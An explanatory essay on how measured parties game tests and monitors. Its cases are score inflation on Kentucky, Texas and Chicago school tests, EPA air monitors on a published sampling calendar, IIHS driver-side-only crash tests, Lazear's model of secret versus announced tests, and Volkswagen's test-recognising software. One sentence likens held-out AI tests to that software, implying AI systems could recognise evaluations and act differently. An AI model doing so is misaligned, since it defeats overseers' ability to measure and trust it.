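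In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results* (1998), Koretz and Sheila Barron examined the gains on Kentucky's state test. Fourth-grade reading scores on that test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994, enough to put the average pupil of 1994 ahead of about 77 per cent of the pupils of 1992. Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP did not improve over those two years. In mathematics, fourth-graders improved on both tests between 1992 and 1996, but the gains on the state test were roughly four times as large.

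In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Kentucky teachers attributed the first score gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills.

Later the state's fourth-graders did become better readers. Their NAEP scores rose between 1994 and 1998, though the result was in doubt because some pupils with disabilities had been excluded. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's own reading test and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported.

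Texas had become famous for test-score gains known as the "Texas miracle". Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. Klein and colleagues found gains of only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP, about the same as in the rest of the country. Fourth-grade mathematics was the exception, with NAEP gains of 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, well above the national average, but gains on the state test were still much larger.

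The two tests also showed opposite trends in the gap between white and black pupils. On NAEP, white fourth-graders scored a standard deviation higher in reading than black fourth-graders in 1998, and the gap had grown slightly since 1994. On the state test, the gap was about half that size and had shrunk substantially. Some of the difference between the tests could be because the state test was too easy, since pupils who already get nearly everything right can't improve much and others catch up with them. But an easy test would also have held down the overall gains, so it can't explain why they were so large.

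NAEP has weaknesses as an audit test. Pupils may not try hard, but that would affect the gains only if their effort changed over time. Texas also excluded more pupils with disabilities from NAEP over the years, which would have raised its scores and made the discrepancy look smaller than it was.

The same paper describes a study of about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, who took three other tests a few weeks after the state test. Schools that do well on one test normally do well on others. Schools' average scores on the three extra tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88, even though two of the tests were in science and one was in mathematics. But the correlations between these averages and the schools' average scores on the state test were only between −0.07 and 0.21. The state test correlated moderately with the others for individual pupils, but it was almost useless for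 comparing the schools. That pattern would arise if some schools had prepared for the state test much more intensively than others. The 20 schools were not typical of Texas, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

### Predictable questions

Texas published its questions after each exam, and the next year's exam had new questions with much the same format and content. The state had a good reason to keep the tests alike, since this made results easier to compare from one year to the next. But teachers could also use the published questions to predict what the next exam would be like.

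In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob (2007) compared individual questions from the Texas test and NAEP to find out why their trends differed. He ruled out some obvious explanations, such as NAEP's open-ended questions and its use of calculators and rulers. Differences in the skills tested and question format explained the larger gains on the state test for fourth-graders but not for eighth-graders, so something else must have contributed to the eighth-grade gap. He also found considerable score inflation in several other states, including some with very different tests.

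In an earlier study, published in 2005, Jacob examined a policy that Chicago introduced in 1996. Pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up a grade, and the city put a school on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils read at the national norm. Scores rose sharply compared with the city's earlier trend and with other large Midwestern cities, but younger pupils did no better on a separate state exam that didn't carry these consequences. The detailed results suggested that pupils had gained skills specific to the Iowa test and were trying harder on it. Schools also placed more pupils in special education and spent less time on science and social studies. The Texas and Kentucky trends alone cannot establish that policy caused the rise in scores, but the comparison with other cities makes this much more likely for Chicago.

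In 2014, Jennings and Bearak tested the role of predictability more directly by analysing mathematics and English tests from three states, question by question. Year after year, a few of the standards in each state's curriculum accounted for a large share of the points, while the tests consistently left out others. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had carried more weight in earlier years.

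The same pupils answered both kinds of question on the same paper, so no audit test was needed. Differences in effort, which complicate any comparison with NAEP, also matter much less. But test writers may have kept returning to the standards that everyone considers most important, and teachers might have emphasised those without looking at an old exam. The result shows that pupils know more about the material the tests usually cover, but not how much the tests caused teachers to emphasise it.

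### Teachers who changed the answers

A high score from reallocation at least reflects the pupils' own answers. In a 2003 study, Brian Jacob and the economist Steven Levitt used two signs of cheating to look for Chicago classrooms where the scores did not reflect the pupils' own work.

One sign of cheating was an unusual rise and fall in a class's scores. If a teacher changes answers this year, the class appears to make enormous progress, but next year the pupils start from what they actually know and most of the gain disappears. A class with an excellent teacher should keep much more of its gain.

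The other was a suspicious pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry is likely to fill in the same run of answers on many sheets, so Jacob and Levitt looked for blocks of identical answers that would be very unlikely if pupils had worked alone. They also looked for unusually similar answers across the whole test, and for pupils who got hard questions right but missed easy ones.

Either sign can appear without cheating, because pupils who had the same lesson may make the same mistakes and a class may have a good year. Jacob and Levitt therefore estimated how common cheating was by comparing how often both signs were extreme in the same classroom with how often that would happen by chance. They concluded that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year.

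Chicago's school authorities later retested more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions, which let the two economists check their method. Scores fell steeply in the classes the economists had flagged as suspicious. Classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers kept those gains, which shows that a large gain can be real.

The Chicago estimate is a minimum, because the method misses careful cheats and teachers who help only a few pupils. *A Realistic Perspective on High-Stakes Testing* is Koretz's reply in Education Next to a reviewer of his book. He adds there that the data came from before No Child Left Behind increased the pressure. He also cites a survey in which 9 to 36 per cent of Kentucky teachers reported various forms of cheating in their own schools. That range isn't comparable with the Chicago estimate, because many teachers can report the same cheating colleague.

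Cheating on the scale found in Chicago could not have produced gains as large as Kentucky's. If teachers in one classroom in twenty raised their pupils' scores by one standard deviation, the average would rise by 0.05 standard deviations, a fifteenth of the rise in Kentucky's reading scores.

### The argument about test security

Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, argues that researchers have blamed high stakes for a problem that lax security causes. He starts with the work of John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor who was surprised that pupils in his state kept scoring above the national average. In 1987 Cannell found that elementary pupils in every state were scoring above it. This became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a radio programme's fictional town where all the children are above average.

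Districts bought these tests from publishers and ran them without outside supervision. Staff could read the questions beforehand, allow extra time, use the same version for years and mark the answers themselves. Cannell suspected cheating, and Phelps complains that later researchers ignored this and wrote about teaching to the test instead.

To test the idea, Phelps took Cannell's figures for how far each state scored above the national median and subtracted the state's real advantage, as estimated from NAEP results. The remainder averaged 10.6 percentage points in states with lax security and 8.9 in states with tight security. But it was 11.4 points in states with some high-stakes testing and 8.2 in states with none. Phelps notes that this second difference isn't statistically significant. It is still larger than the first, which is based on only 12 states with lax security and 6 with tight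 security, so his data can't settle the matter for either side.

Part of the dispute is over what "high-stakes" means. Phelps applies the term only to tests with important consequences attached by law or regulation, and by that definition all but one of Cannell's tests were low-stakes. The researchers he criticises also counted newspaper publicity. Cannell's results do show that scores can become inflated even when no money or formal penalty depends on them, as long as somebody cares how they look.

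Phelps is right that a low-stakes test run by the district itself is a poor check on another test. But this objection doesn't apply to the comparisons with NAEP in Kentucky and Texas. He regards NAEP as safe from manipulation because outsiders run it and nobody can trace the results to a school. He also dismisses the 1991 study because it doesn't identify the district or the tests. That secrecy prevents anyone from repeating the study, but its parallel form of the test provides evidence against the leaks and altered answers he suspects.

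Another argument is that coaching hardly works. An analysis of 21 studies of coaching for the SAT, the American college entrance test, found gains of 0.09 standard deviations in the verbal part and 0.16 in mathematics. These effects are small, but they come mostly from short courses. A school can organise a whole year's lessons around an exam, and much of what it does will be reallocation rather than coaching.

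### Gains that were real

Pupils can still learn when scores are inflated. Phelps cites several studies in which pupils subject to high-stakes exams did better on outside tests. In one, white eighth-graders at schools with minimum competency exams scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on NAEP reading than those at schools without them, and the difference for black eighth-graders was 0.38. Fourth-graders showed no advantage. The schools may differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show that the exams caused the better results.

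Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob used a stronger design. They compared states that had introduced consequences for schools before No Child Left Behind with states that had to start when the law took effect. If the law made a difference, NAEP scores should have risen more in the second group, relative to earlier trends. By 2007, fourth-grade mathematics scores had done so by about 0.23 standard deviations. Eighth-graders gained less, and they found no improvement in reading.

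Koretz accepts that accountability produced part of the NAEP gains in mathematics, but he has three reservations. The gains seem to fade before pupils finish high school. Two other assessments, including an international one, show much smaller improvements. Teachers also took time from other subjects to teach mathematics, so some of the gain may have come at the expense of those subjects.

David Deming and colleagues followed Texas pupils of the 1990s into adulthood, so they didn't have to choose an audit test. In high schools at risk of the lowest official rating, pupils did better on the state exam, were more likely to complete a four-year degree, and earned more at age 25. But pressure on schools to reach a higher rating brought no overall benefit, and low-scoring pupils in those schools ended up with less education and lower earnings. Scores on a gamed test can thus accompany real benefits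 for some pupils and harm to others, which an average gap between two tests would not show.

### State trends since 2009

*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) is the most recent large comparison of state tests with NAEP. It covers reading and mathematics results in grades 4 and 8 from 2009 to 2024. Each of its 628 observations is a two-year change in one state, grade and subject. It excludes periods in which a state changed its test or pass marks, and the pandemic years from 2019 to 2022.

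NAEP trends are noisy because the sample is around 1,750 pupils per state. Since 2015, only about 38 per cent of the variation in observed two-year NAEP changes has reflected real differences between states. Random error is typically 0.04 or 0.05 standard deviations, so a small discrepancy in one state over two years proves very little. The Kentucky gap in reading was far too large to be random error.

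On average, state scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. Two earlier studies had put the difference at about 0.08, one using four states in the 1990s and the other using 26 states between 2003 and 2005. Since 2015, state scores have risen by an average of 0.04 every two years, while NAEP scores have fallen slightly.

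Score inflation would produce this discrepancy, but the three researchers point out that better alignment between a state's curriculum and its test could too. If a state adds a topic to its curriculum and tests it, pupils may really learn that topic without improving on NAEP, which might not cover it. The results for separate periods don't support a simple explanation based on penalties. The difference was 0.056 in 2009 to 2011 and practically zero in the next two years. It was above 0.05 again in 2017 to 2019 and in 2022 to 2024, after Congress had relaxed the penalties.

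State test scores still show more progress than NAEP scores do, though the difference is smaller than it once was. To find out how much of the difference is score inflation, researchers would need to know which questions produced the gains.

### Audit questions inside the live test

In 2010 Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed getting that information from self-monitoring assessments. Most questions on these official exams are of the usual type, and a few are audit items, which cover the same knowledge but differ from past questions in ways that should keep narrow preparation from helping.

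A regular question on Pythagoras' theorem might give sides of 3 and 4. An audit item might give sides of 4 and 7, so that memorising whole-number triangles doesn't help. Suppose that over three years the share of right answers rises from 50 to 70 per cent on regular questions and from 40 to 45 per cent on audit items. The gain on regular questions is 15 points larger, which suggests score inflation, but the comparison is rough because a point can be easier to gain on one question than on another.

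Audit items inside the exam have several advantages over NAEP. Pupils answer them on the same day as the other questions and don't know which ones they are, so effort should be equal. The items can stay within the state's own curriculum, which reduces the alignment problem. And because every pupil takes the exam, the state can look for inflation in individual schools.

Unfamiliar questions are hard to write well because they may test whether pupils can cope with surprise as well as whether they know the material. A low score on them in a single year therefore doesn't demonstrate inflation. Officials also need an earlier baseline or a comparison with pupils who had no reason to prepare. They have to keep writing new questions, because teachers will prepare pupils for the old ones once they have seen them.

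Koretz and colleagues ran the first trials in New York State's mathematics exams for grades 4, 7 and 8. They found differences in scores between regular and audit items that suggested inflation. The trials showed that a state can put audit items into a live exam, but not that doing so changes how teachers prepare pupils. For that to happen, the results would have to count when the state judges a school.

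### One test for pay and another for measurement

Neal has argued that a single test cannot both track achievement over time and judge teachers, because tracking requires tests that are similar from year to year, and that similarity makes coaching easy. Klein and colleagues had also suggested separate measures, one for decisions about pupils and another, given to samples of pupils by outside administrators, for decisions about teachers and schools.

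In a paper published in 2012, Gadi Barlevy and Neal worked out a scheme called pay for percentile. Officials group each pupil with pupils in other schools who started the year at a similar level. At the end of the year all of them take the same test, and the officials calculate the share of the group that the pupil outscored. A teacher with *N* pupils receives

pay = base + *b* × (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ) / *N*

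where each *q* is one pupil's share, the last of them belongs to pupil *N*, and *b* is the size of the bonus. If a teacher has two pupils who outscored 60 and 40 per cent of their groups, the average is 0.5 and she receives half of *b*.

Because only the ranking within each group matters, officials never have to compare this year's scores with last year's. They can use a completely new test every time, with different formats and topics, so last year's paper is a poor guide for coaching. Every pupil also counts, including those far from a pass mark. Officials track achievement over time with a separate test that has no consequences for teachers. Barlevy and Neal showed mathematically that, under certain conditions, the scheme leads teachers to put in the amount of effort that is best for society.

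The scheme still rewards cheating, since a teacher can improve her pupils' ranks by correcting their answers, so it needs the outside supervision that Phelps calls for. It also doesn't protect subjects that neither test covers. Teachers might also object to competing with colleagues on an exam whose format they aren't told, although they would all be in the same position.

Field trials of pay for percentile have had mixed results. In rural China it raised mathematics achievement by about 0.15 standard deviations and outperformed two simpler bonus schemes. In rural Uganda it did not raise mathematics scores overall, but fewer pupils dropped out. In Tanzania a simpler bonus for each pupil who reached a set level of skill worked at least as well as pay for percentile. These trials examined whether the bonus made teachers more effective. They were not designed to show whether using a new kind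 of test each year stops coaching, though that is the main reason to prefer pay for percentile where score inflation is the problem.

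## Air monitors on a known schedule and crash tests of one side of the car

A school's audit test always differs from its official test in several ways, so people can dispute what a gap in scores means. Air monitoring and crash testing allow cleaner comparisons. Many American air monitors run only on dates that the EPA used to publish in advance, while satellites pass over the same places every day. For several years, American crash testers used one of their hardest tests only on the driver's side, although the passenger's side is nearly a mirror image.

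### Monitors that run one day in six

Every US county has to keep fine particles in outdoor air below national limits. If a county fails, its factories face stricter permits, and the state can eventually lose federal money for roads. The traditional monitor draws air through a filter, which a technician collects and a laboratory weighs. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) cites EPA estimates of about $21,000 a year for a site that samples every sixth day and $41,000 for one that samples daily. To save money, the EPA let many sites sample every third or sixth day, and it posted each year's dates on its website.

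All sites on the six-day cycle sample on the same dates. Because a week has seven days, sampling falls equally often on each day of the week. Traffic and factories follow a weekly cycle, but it is hard to think of anything other than the monitoring that changes every six days.

Zou, an economist, filled in the missing days with measurements from a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning. Its instrument estimates how much sunlight the particles in the air scatter and absorb in each 10 by 10 km square. This is a rough substitute for a ground monitor, because the satellite measures the whole column of air at a single moment of the day and can't detect particles under clouds. But these flaws would bias the comparison only if they differed between sampling days and other days.

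For each site and day from 2001 to 2013, he estimated

log(particles) = *β* × off + controls

where "off" is 1 on days without sampling and 0 on sampling days, and the controls cover the site, season, weekday and weather. Across 1,193 sites, *β* was 0.016, so the air held about 1.6 per cent more particles on unmonitored days. The 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 2.4 per cent, and the estimate is practically the same without the controls. Pollution was about level on the five unmonitored days and dipped on the sixth.

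### What rules out coincidence

The best evidence that monitoring caused the dip comes from 490 sites that stopped monitoring. The EPA's calendar continued, so Zou knew which days they would have sampled on. The gap averaged 2.1 per cent while the sites were operating and disappeared after they closed. He also found no gap around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants, most of which followed the same calendar but had no legal limit to enforce.

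Sites that sample every day show no significant gap on the six-day cycle either, but the interval runs from about −1.3 to 1.8 per cent, so it doesn't exclude a gap as large as the one at the six-day sites.

After monitoring sites closed, pollution there rose by a little over 2 per cent on the former sampling days and hardly at all on other days, compared with similar sites that stayed open. People had apparently been cutting pollution on sampling days rather than postponing it to the next day.

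They did so mostly when a county was at risk of exceeding the annual limit for fine particles, which was then 15 micrograms per cubic metre. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when the county's average for the previous month had been above that limit, and there was almost no gap when it had been well below. Readings from earlier or later months made no difference.

The average gap is too small to mislead regulators much. If pollution at ground level varies in proportion to the satellite measure, a monitor that runs only on sampling days understates the true average by about 1.3 per cent. But with a gap of 7 per cent, a monthly reading of 14.2 corresponds to a true average of about 15, so a county at the limit could appear to be below it.

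### Who is cutting pollution

Large gaps were more common in counties with a lot of wood-product manufacturing or mining. Wood plants run at about 60 per cent of capacity, so they can move production between days more easily than a coal power station that runs around the clock. The pattern is only a correlation between counties, and Zou did not observe any plant changing its schedule. Industry representatives have told the EPA that planning production around the monitoring calendar wouldn't be worthwhile.

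Zou doubts that factories could coordinate this by themselves, since they rarely see last month's readings. Local air agencies see the readings, and their counties face penalties too. Some evidence of their involvement comes from "Action Day" warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy when the air is likely to be bad. Between 2004 and 2013, agencies were about 10 per cent more likely to issue a warning on a sampling day. Zou estimates that the sampling schedule influenced about 100 of the 6,232 warnings.

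These warnings can't explain the gap. The extra ones affected only about one sampling day in a thousand in any given area, so even if each had cut pollution by a tenth, the average would have fallen by 0.01 per cent. But they suggest that some officials considered the sampling schedule when issuing them. Officials may also have asked factories to cut back, but Zou could not measure that.

### A government check with different results

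The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) repeated the comparison for 2014 to 2020, using modelled particle levels instead of raw satellite data. When monitors were off, pollution was about 9 per cent higher around sites that sample every third day and 4 per cent higher around sites that sample daily, where monitors are off mainly when something is missing or broken. The result for sites that sample every sixth day was inconclusive.

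This result supports Zou less than it appears to. He found a gap at sites monitored every six days, but no significant gap overall at sites monitored every three days. The inspectors also used a much simpler method that did not control for site, season or weather, and they did not exclude days with wildfire smoke. Their modelled pollution levels were based partly on ground monitor readings, which exist only for days when a monitor was running, so some of the gap could come from the model.

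The inspectors also tested 877 sites individually. Among 423 intermittent sites, 151 had significantly dirtier air when their monitors were off and 17 had cleaner air. Among 609 daily sites the numbers were 22 and 24, about what one would expect without gaming. The imbalance at the intermittent sites is harder to dismiss, though the model could explain part of that too. The inspectors stressed that their results do not indicate malicious behaviour at any particular site. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but according to the EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency never shared those analyses.

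The inspectors describe one company that allegedly gamed a monitor without relying on a known schedule. In 2017 Texas gave the company readings from an air monitor every five minutes. According to a news organisation, the company used them to adjust its emissions so that a nearby monitor would detect less. Oklahoma had given the same company similar access, and withdrew it after receiving a similar allegation.

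Agencies can also avoid recording high pollution by not running the monitor. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors for strategic shutdowns and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. An internal EPA analysis in 2022 found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites were missing a larger share of data on high-pollution days than on others, though the network as a whole showed no such pattern. In an interview with the magazine Resources, Zou described an EPA Acid Rain Program rule that removes the motive. When a power plant's data fall below a required level of completeness, the agency fills the gaps with the highest recent reading.

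### Hiding the calendar

In December 2024 the EPA stopped publishing future sampling dates. Visitors to its *Sampling Schedule Calendar* page now have to ask a regional contact for calendars from 2025 onwards. This probably won't have much effect, because state and local agencies, which Zou suspects of coordinating the cuts, still receive the dates. Anyone with the 2024 calendar can also work out later dates by counting forward six days at a time, as long as the EPA keeps to the same cycle.

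A random schedule would be harder to predict, but technicians and laboratories need to know the dates in advance, and local officials could pass them on. Continuous monitors avoid the problem by measuring every hour. They cost more to buy but less to run, and the inspectors put their average total cost at about $22,000 a year as of January 2025, compared with $41,000 for filter-based monitors. Sites with only intermittent monitors fell from 58 per cent of the fine-particle network in 2014 to 20 per cent in 2023. The EPA also agreed to build a tool by the end of January 2026 to screen for sites with suspicious gaps.

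### Crash tests on the driver's side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American organisation that rates cars by crashing them. In 2012 it introduced the small-overlap test, in which a car hits a barrier at 40 mph with only the outer quarter of its front. The test imitates clipping a tree or another car, and it is hard to pass because the barrier misses the main structure that absorbs a frontal crash. IIHS ran it only on the driver's side, since a car always has a driver but not always a passenger.

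Carmakers responded quickly, and by 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 models. Nearly three-quarters of these models earned a good rating afterwards. IIHS crashed the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings to find out whether passengers had benefited too. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives provisional ratings on its usual scale of good, acceptable, marginal and poor. Intrusion is how far the crash pushes parts of the car into the cabin.

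| Car | Passenger-side rating | Compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson (2016) | Good | Slightly more intrusion |
| Buick Encore (2015) | Acceptable | Almost identical structure, but the dummy's head slid between the airbags |
| Honda CR-V (2015) | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| Mazda CX-5 (2015) | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| Subaru Forester (2014) | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
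| Nissan Rogue (2014) | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; the door's hinge pillar tore off |
| Toyota RAV4 (2015) | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

With the bumper covers off, engineers could see structural differences between the two sides only in the RAV4 and the Rogue. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical but performed much worse on the passenger's side. IIHS thinks their makers probably used a stronger material or a few extra millimetres of metal on the driver's side, which an inspection would not reveal. The RAV4's history fits this explanation. According to Torque News, its driver's side was rated poor in 2013 and good after a redesign in 2015. In 2016 its passenger side was rated poor, as the driver's side had been before the redesign.

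Some difference between the sides is normal. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's footwell, and two crashes of the same model are never exactly alike. IIHS thinks these factors could account for the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V, but 13 inches is far too much for them to explain.

IIHS also crashed the passenger's side of a RAV4 and a CR-V in its older moderate-overlap test, in which the barrier covers 40 per cent of the front. Both did about as well as on the driver's side. Testers in countries that drive on the left use a similar test on the side where the passenger sits in America, so makers that sell worldwide have a reason to strengthen both sides for it. No other organisation ran the small-overlap test, so makers faced it only on the driver's side, and in that test the RAV4 was weaker on the passenger's side.

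Seven SUVs are too few to show how common this was across the market. The makers didn't hide anything, and IIHS had even encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models sooner. But buyers couldn't tell from its awards that the two sides differed. The RAV4, the Rogue and the Forester are all on its list of 2016 Top Safety Picks, which required a good small-overlap rating only for the driver. The 2017 criteria were the same in this respect. IIHS had said in 2016 that it might begin rating the passenger's side the next year, and it did so late in 2017.

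### Adding a condition that nobody prepared for

In both cases the official measurements were accurate. The air was cleaner on sampling days, and drivers were safer. People were wrong to assume the same was true on other days or for front-seat passengers.

Carmakers shifted effort toward what IIHS tested, and drivers benefited on every trip. The air-monitoring case is closer to test recognition, because the improvement lasted only as long as the test. But it required only knowledge of the monitoring schedule, not hidden software, and asking residents to drive less on a smoggy day is legal.

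The effect Zou found is so small that he needed hundreds of thousands of observations to detect it, and even then he couldn't say who caused it. In the crash tests, though, one car was almost enough to show an effect, and engineers could see or reasonably guess what the maker had done.

A regulator can use the same design by adding an untested condition to an existing test. The useful quantity is

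excess gap = (untested − tested, where the result counts) − (untested − tested, where it does not)

with each result expressed as pollution, intrusion or some other harm. The second bracket removes differences that would exist anyway, such as the bracing around the pedals. For the closed monitoring sites, the gap was 2.1 per cent before closure and −0.1 per cent afterwards, so the excess was 2.2 percentage points. IIHS had no cars that were exempt from its test, but the moderate-overlap crashes served much the same purpose.

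The untested condition should differ from the tested one in a way that matters little to anyone who isn't thinking about the test, such as the date or the side of the car. The regulator also needs a measurement that the tested party does not control. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper on China, uses satellite data for this. After a reform put private firms in charge of keeping local interference out of monitoring stations, station readings showed steadily cleaner air, while satellite measurements of pollution fell at first and then stayed flat.

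A gap at a single site or in a single product is usually a reason to investigate rather than proof of guilt. For example, about as many of the inspectors' daily monitors were off on cleaner days as on dirtier ones. Once a regulator announces that it will keep testing the new condition, the tested parties will prepare for that too. IIHS wanted carmakers to do this for front passengers, but it would have to crash the cars in some other way to find out whether they were still neglecting what it didn't test.

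## When announcing a test does better than keeping it secret

The EPA has responded to gaming partly by keeping secret its air-sampling dates and how it might test cars. But secrecy can discourage people from preparing at all. If an exam might ask about anything, any particular topic is unlikely to come up, and a pupil who finds the subject hard may decide not to study. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, worked out when this effect makes an announced test better than a secret one. A revised version appeared as *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006).

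### Secret and announced questions

Before an exam, a pupil chooses which of *n* items to learn. The exam will ask about *m* of them. She loses *K* for each question she can't answer, and learning an item takes effort *V*. For now, *V* is the same for every item.

If the questions are secret, each item has an *m*/*n* chance of coming up, so she loses (*m*/*n*)*K* on average for each item she doesn't learn. She learns everything if *V* is lower than that and nothing if it is higher. If the examiner announces the questions, she loses *K* for each announced item she skips and nothing for the others, so she learns exactly the *m* announced items as long as *V* is below *K*.

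Suppose a test has 10 questions drawn from 100 items, and a student loses 50 points for each question she misses. If the questions are secret, she loses 5 points on average for each item she skips. If learning an item takes effort worth 3 points to her, she learns all 100, whereas she would have learned only 10 if the questions had been announced. If the effort is worth 8 points, she learns nothing when the questions are secret but still learns 10 items when they are announced.

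Lazear makes the same argument about police and speeding. A few patrols at secret locations on a large road network may not deter anyone, but drivers will at least slow down where they know the police are waiting. In 2004 the California Highway Patrol announced on television that it would check for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80.

### Announcing part of the domain

The examiner can also name a pool of items and draw the questions at random from it. With a pool of *P* items, skipping one costs the pupil *mK*/*P* on average, so she learns the whole pool if

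*P* < *mK*/*V*

At a cost of 8 per item, the limit is 500/8, or 62.5. The examiner can therefore announce a pool of 62 items and the pupil will learn them all, about six times as many as she would learn if she knew the exact questions.

| Cost of learning an item | Learnt if secret | Learnt if announced exactly | Learnt with the best pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 8 | 0 | 10 | 62 |
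| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Announcing the exact questions is the best policy only when learning costs almost as much as failing. But a large pool is risky if the examiner doesn't know the pupil's costs. With 63 items in the pool, the average loss drops just below 8, so a pupil whose cost is 8 learns nothing. A pool of 40 is safer because she will learn it if her cost is 12.5 or less.

In practice some items are harder than others, and some pupils learn faster. Lazear gives an example in which the effort of learning an item ranges from zero to twice the loss for a missed question, which is 0 to 100 on the scale used here. If most items are near the hard end, pupils learn 0.25 items on average under secrecy and 2.5 if the questions are announced. If most are near the easy end, they learn 9.75 under secrecy and 7.5 if the questions are announced. If items are spread evenly across the range, pupils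 learn 5 either way, but secrecy is still better because they learn only items that take less than 5 units of effort, while announcing the questions leads them to learn some that take nearly 50.

Lazear thinks this explains some classroom practices. Young children get a list of the ten words in Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may learn only the general subject of an exam. He also defends predictable tests for failing schools, because teachers who would otherwise achieve very little will at least teach what is on the test. The long-term benefits for pupils in the lowest-rated Texas schools are partly consistent with this argument, but the study that found them compared levels of pressure, not predictable tests with unpredictable ones.

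### Higher stakes and more questions

The argument for announcing the test holds only if the examiner cannot raise the penalty or ask more questions. If each item takes 8 units of effort to learn, a penalty above 80 would make the pupil learn all 100 items for a secret exam. Asking 17 questions instead of 10 would have the same effect.

Lazear writes that a school free to set its teachers' pay should leave the whole domain open to testing and multiply the penalty to make up for the small chance that any one item is tested. If society gains 20 from each item a pupil learns and the exam covers a tenth of the items, the teacher should lose 200 for each question a pupil misses. Few schools could do this, because unions and other institutions limit how much a teacher can lose. A penalty that large would also make pay depend heavily on luck.

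Raising the stakes also gives people more reason to find out what the test contains. With a penalty of 50, the pupil who finds learning hard doesn't study for a secret exam and loses 500. If she gets hold of the questions, she loses only 80 in effort by learning them, so the leak is worth 420 to her. With a penalty of 81, she would spend 800 in effort learning all 100 items. The same leak would then save her 720, and she would learn only 10 items. Lazear notes this tendency but doesn't build it into the model, so the model probably overstates how well secrecy works when the stakes are high.

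### Incentives and measurements

Lazear treats a test mainly as an incentive. A regulator usually also wants to know whether a car is clean or a school is teaching well, and an announced test is worse for that purpose. The pupil who learns the ten announced items gets full marks while knowing a tenth of the material. In the simple version of the model, she scores either 0 or 100 per cent on a secret exam, and either score accurately reflects what she knows. At a cost of 8 per item, she learns more if the questions are announced, but her score overstates what she knows.

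However, some of the rise in scores after an announcement reflects real learning. Lazear points out that announcing what will be tested directs pupils to those items and also gets some pupils to study who otherwise wouldn't.

If the penalty comes from people who read the score, such as employers or car buyers, announcing the questions may weaken it, because they learn less from the score and have less reason to act on it. An examiner who announces a pool of questions can limit this effect by reporting the score as a result for that pool only. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) model a regulator whose inspections both reveal a firm's quality and give the firm a reason to maintain it. That regulator's position is closer to that of an agency that approves cars.

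### Why secrecy fails against test recognition

Secrecy works in Lazear's model because the pupil has to choose what to learn before she knows what will be on the exam. Volkswagen didn't have to make such a choice in advance, because its software could run the engine cleanly whenever the driving looked like a test.

Suppose the 100 items are stretches of driving, ten of which an inspector will measure without saying which. Keeping emissions low costs the carmaker 3 per stretch, and each bad reading costs it 50. If the carmaker can't tell which stretches are being measured, it keeps emissions low on all 100. If it can always tell during a stretch whether it is being measured, it keeps emissions low only on the ten that are. The inspector then gets the same result as if he had announced the ten stretches beforehand.

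Recognizing the test is worthwhile if it costs less than (*n* − *m*)*V*, which is 270 here. A carmaker's savings grow with every car sold, while the software costs about the same to write however many cars use it.

Hiding the content of a test helps only if the tested party uses that content to recognise the test. Keeping the sequence of speeds secret does nothing against software that detects a test only by checking whether anyone is turning the steering wheel. A surprise date doesn't help either if the test looks different from ordinary use, and held-out AI tests have the same problem. The inspector has to make the test look like normal driving or take measurements during normal driving.

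### Announced police crackdowns

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows why police might announce that they will concentrate on an arbitrary group of people. In its example, 50 of 100 citizens never commit crimes, and the other 50 offend unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people but can't tell the two kinds apart. If they check people at random, everyone has a 50 per cent chance of being checked, so all 50 potential criminals offend. If they announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, and half of each kind has brown eyes, only the 25 potential criminals without brown eyes offend.

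Crackdowns, which concentrate checks on some groups, work when light policing has little effect and heavier policing has a lot. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police then generally need no more than two levels of intensity. If each additional check on a group deters fewer people than the one before, the police should spread their checks evenly instead.

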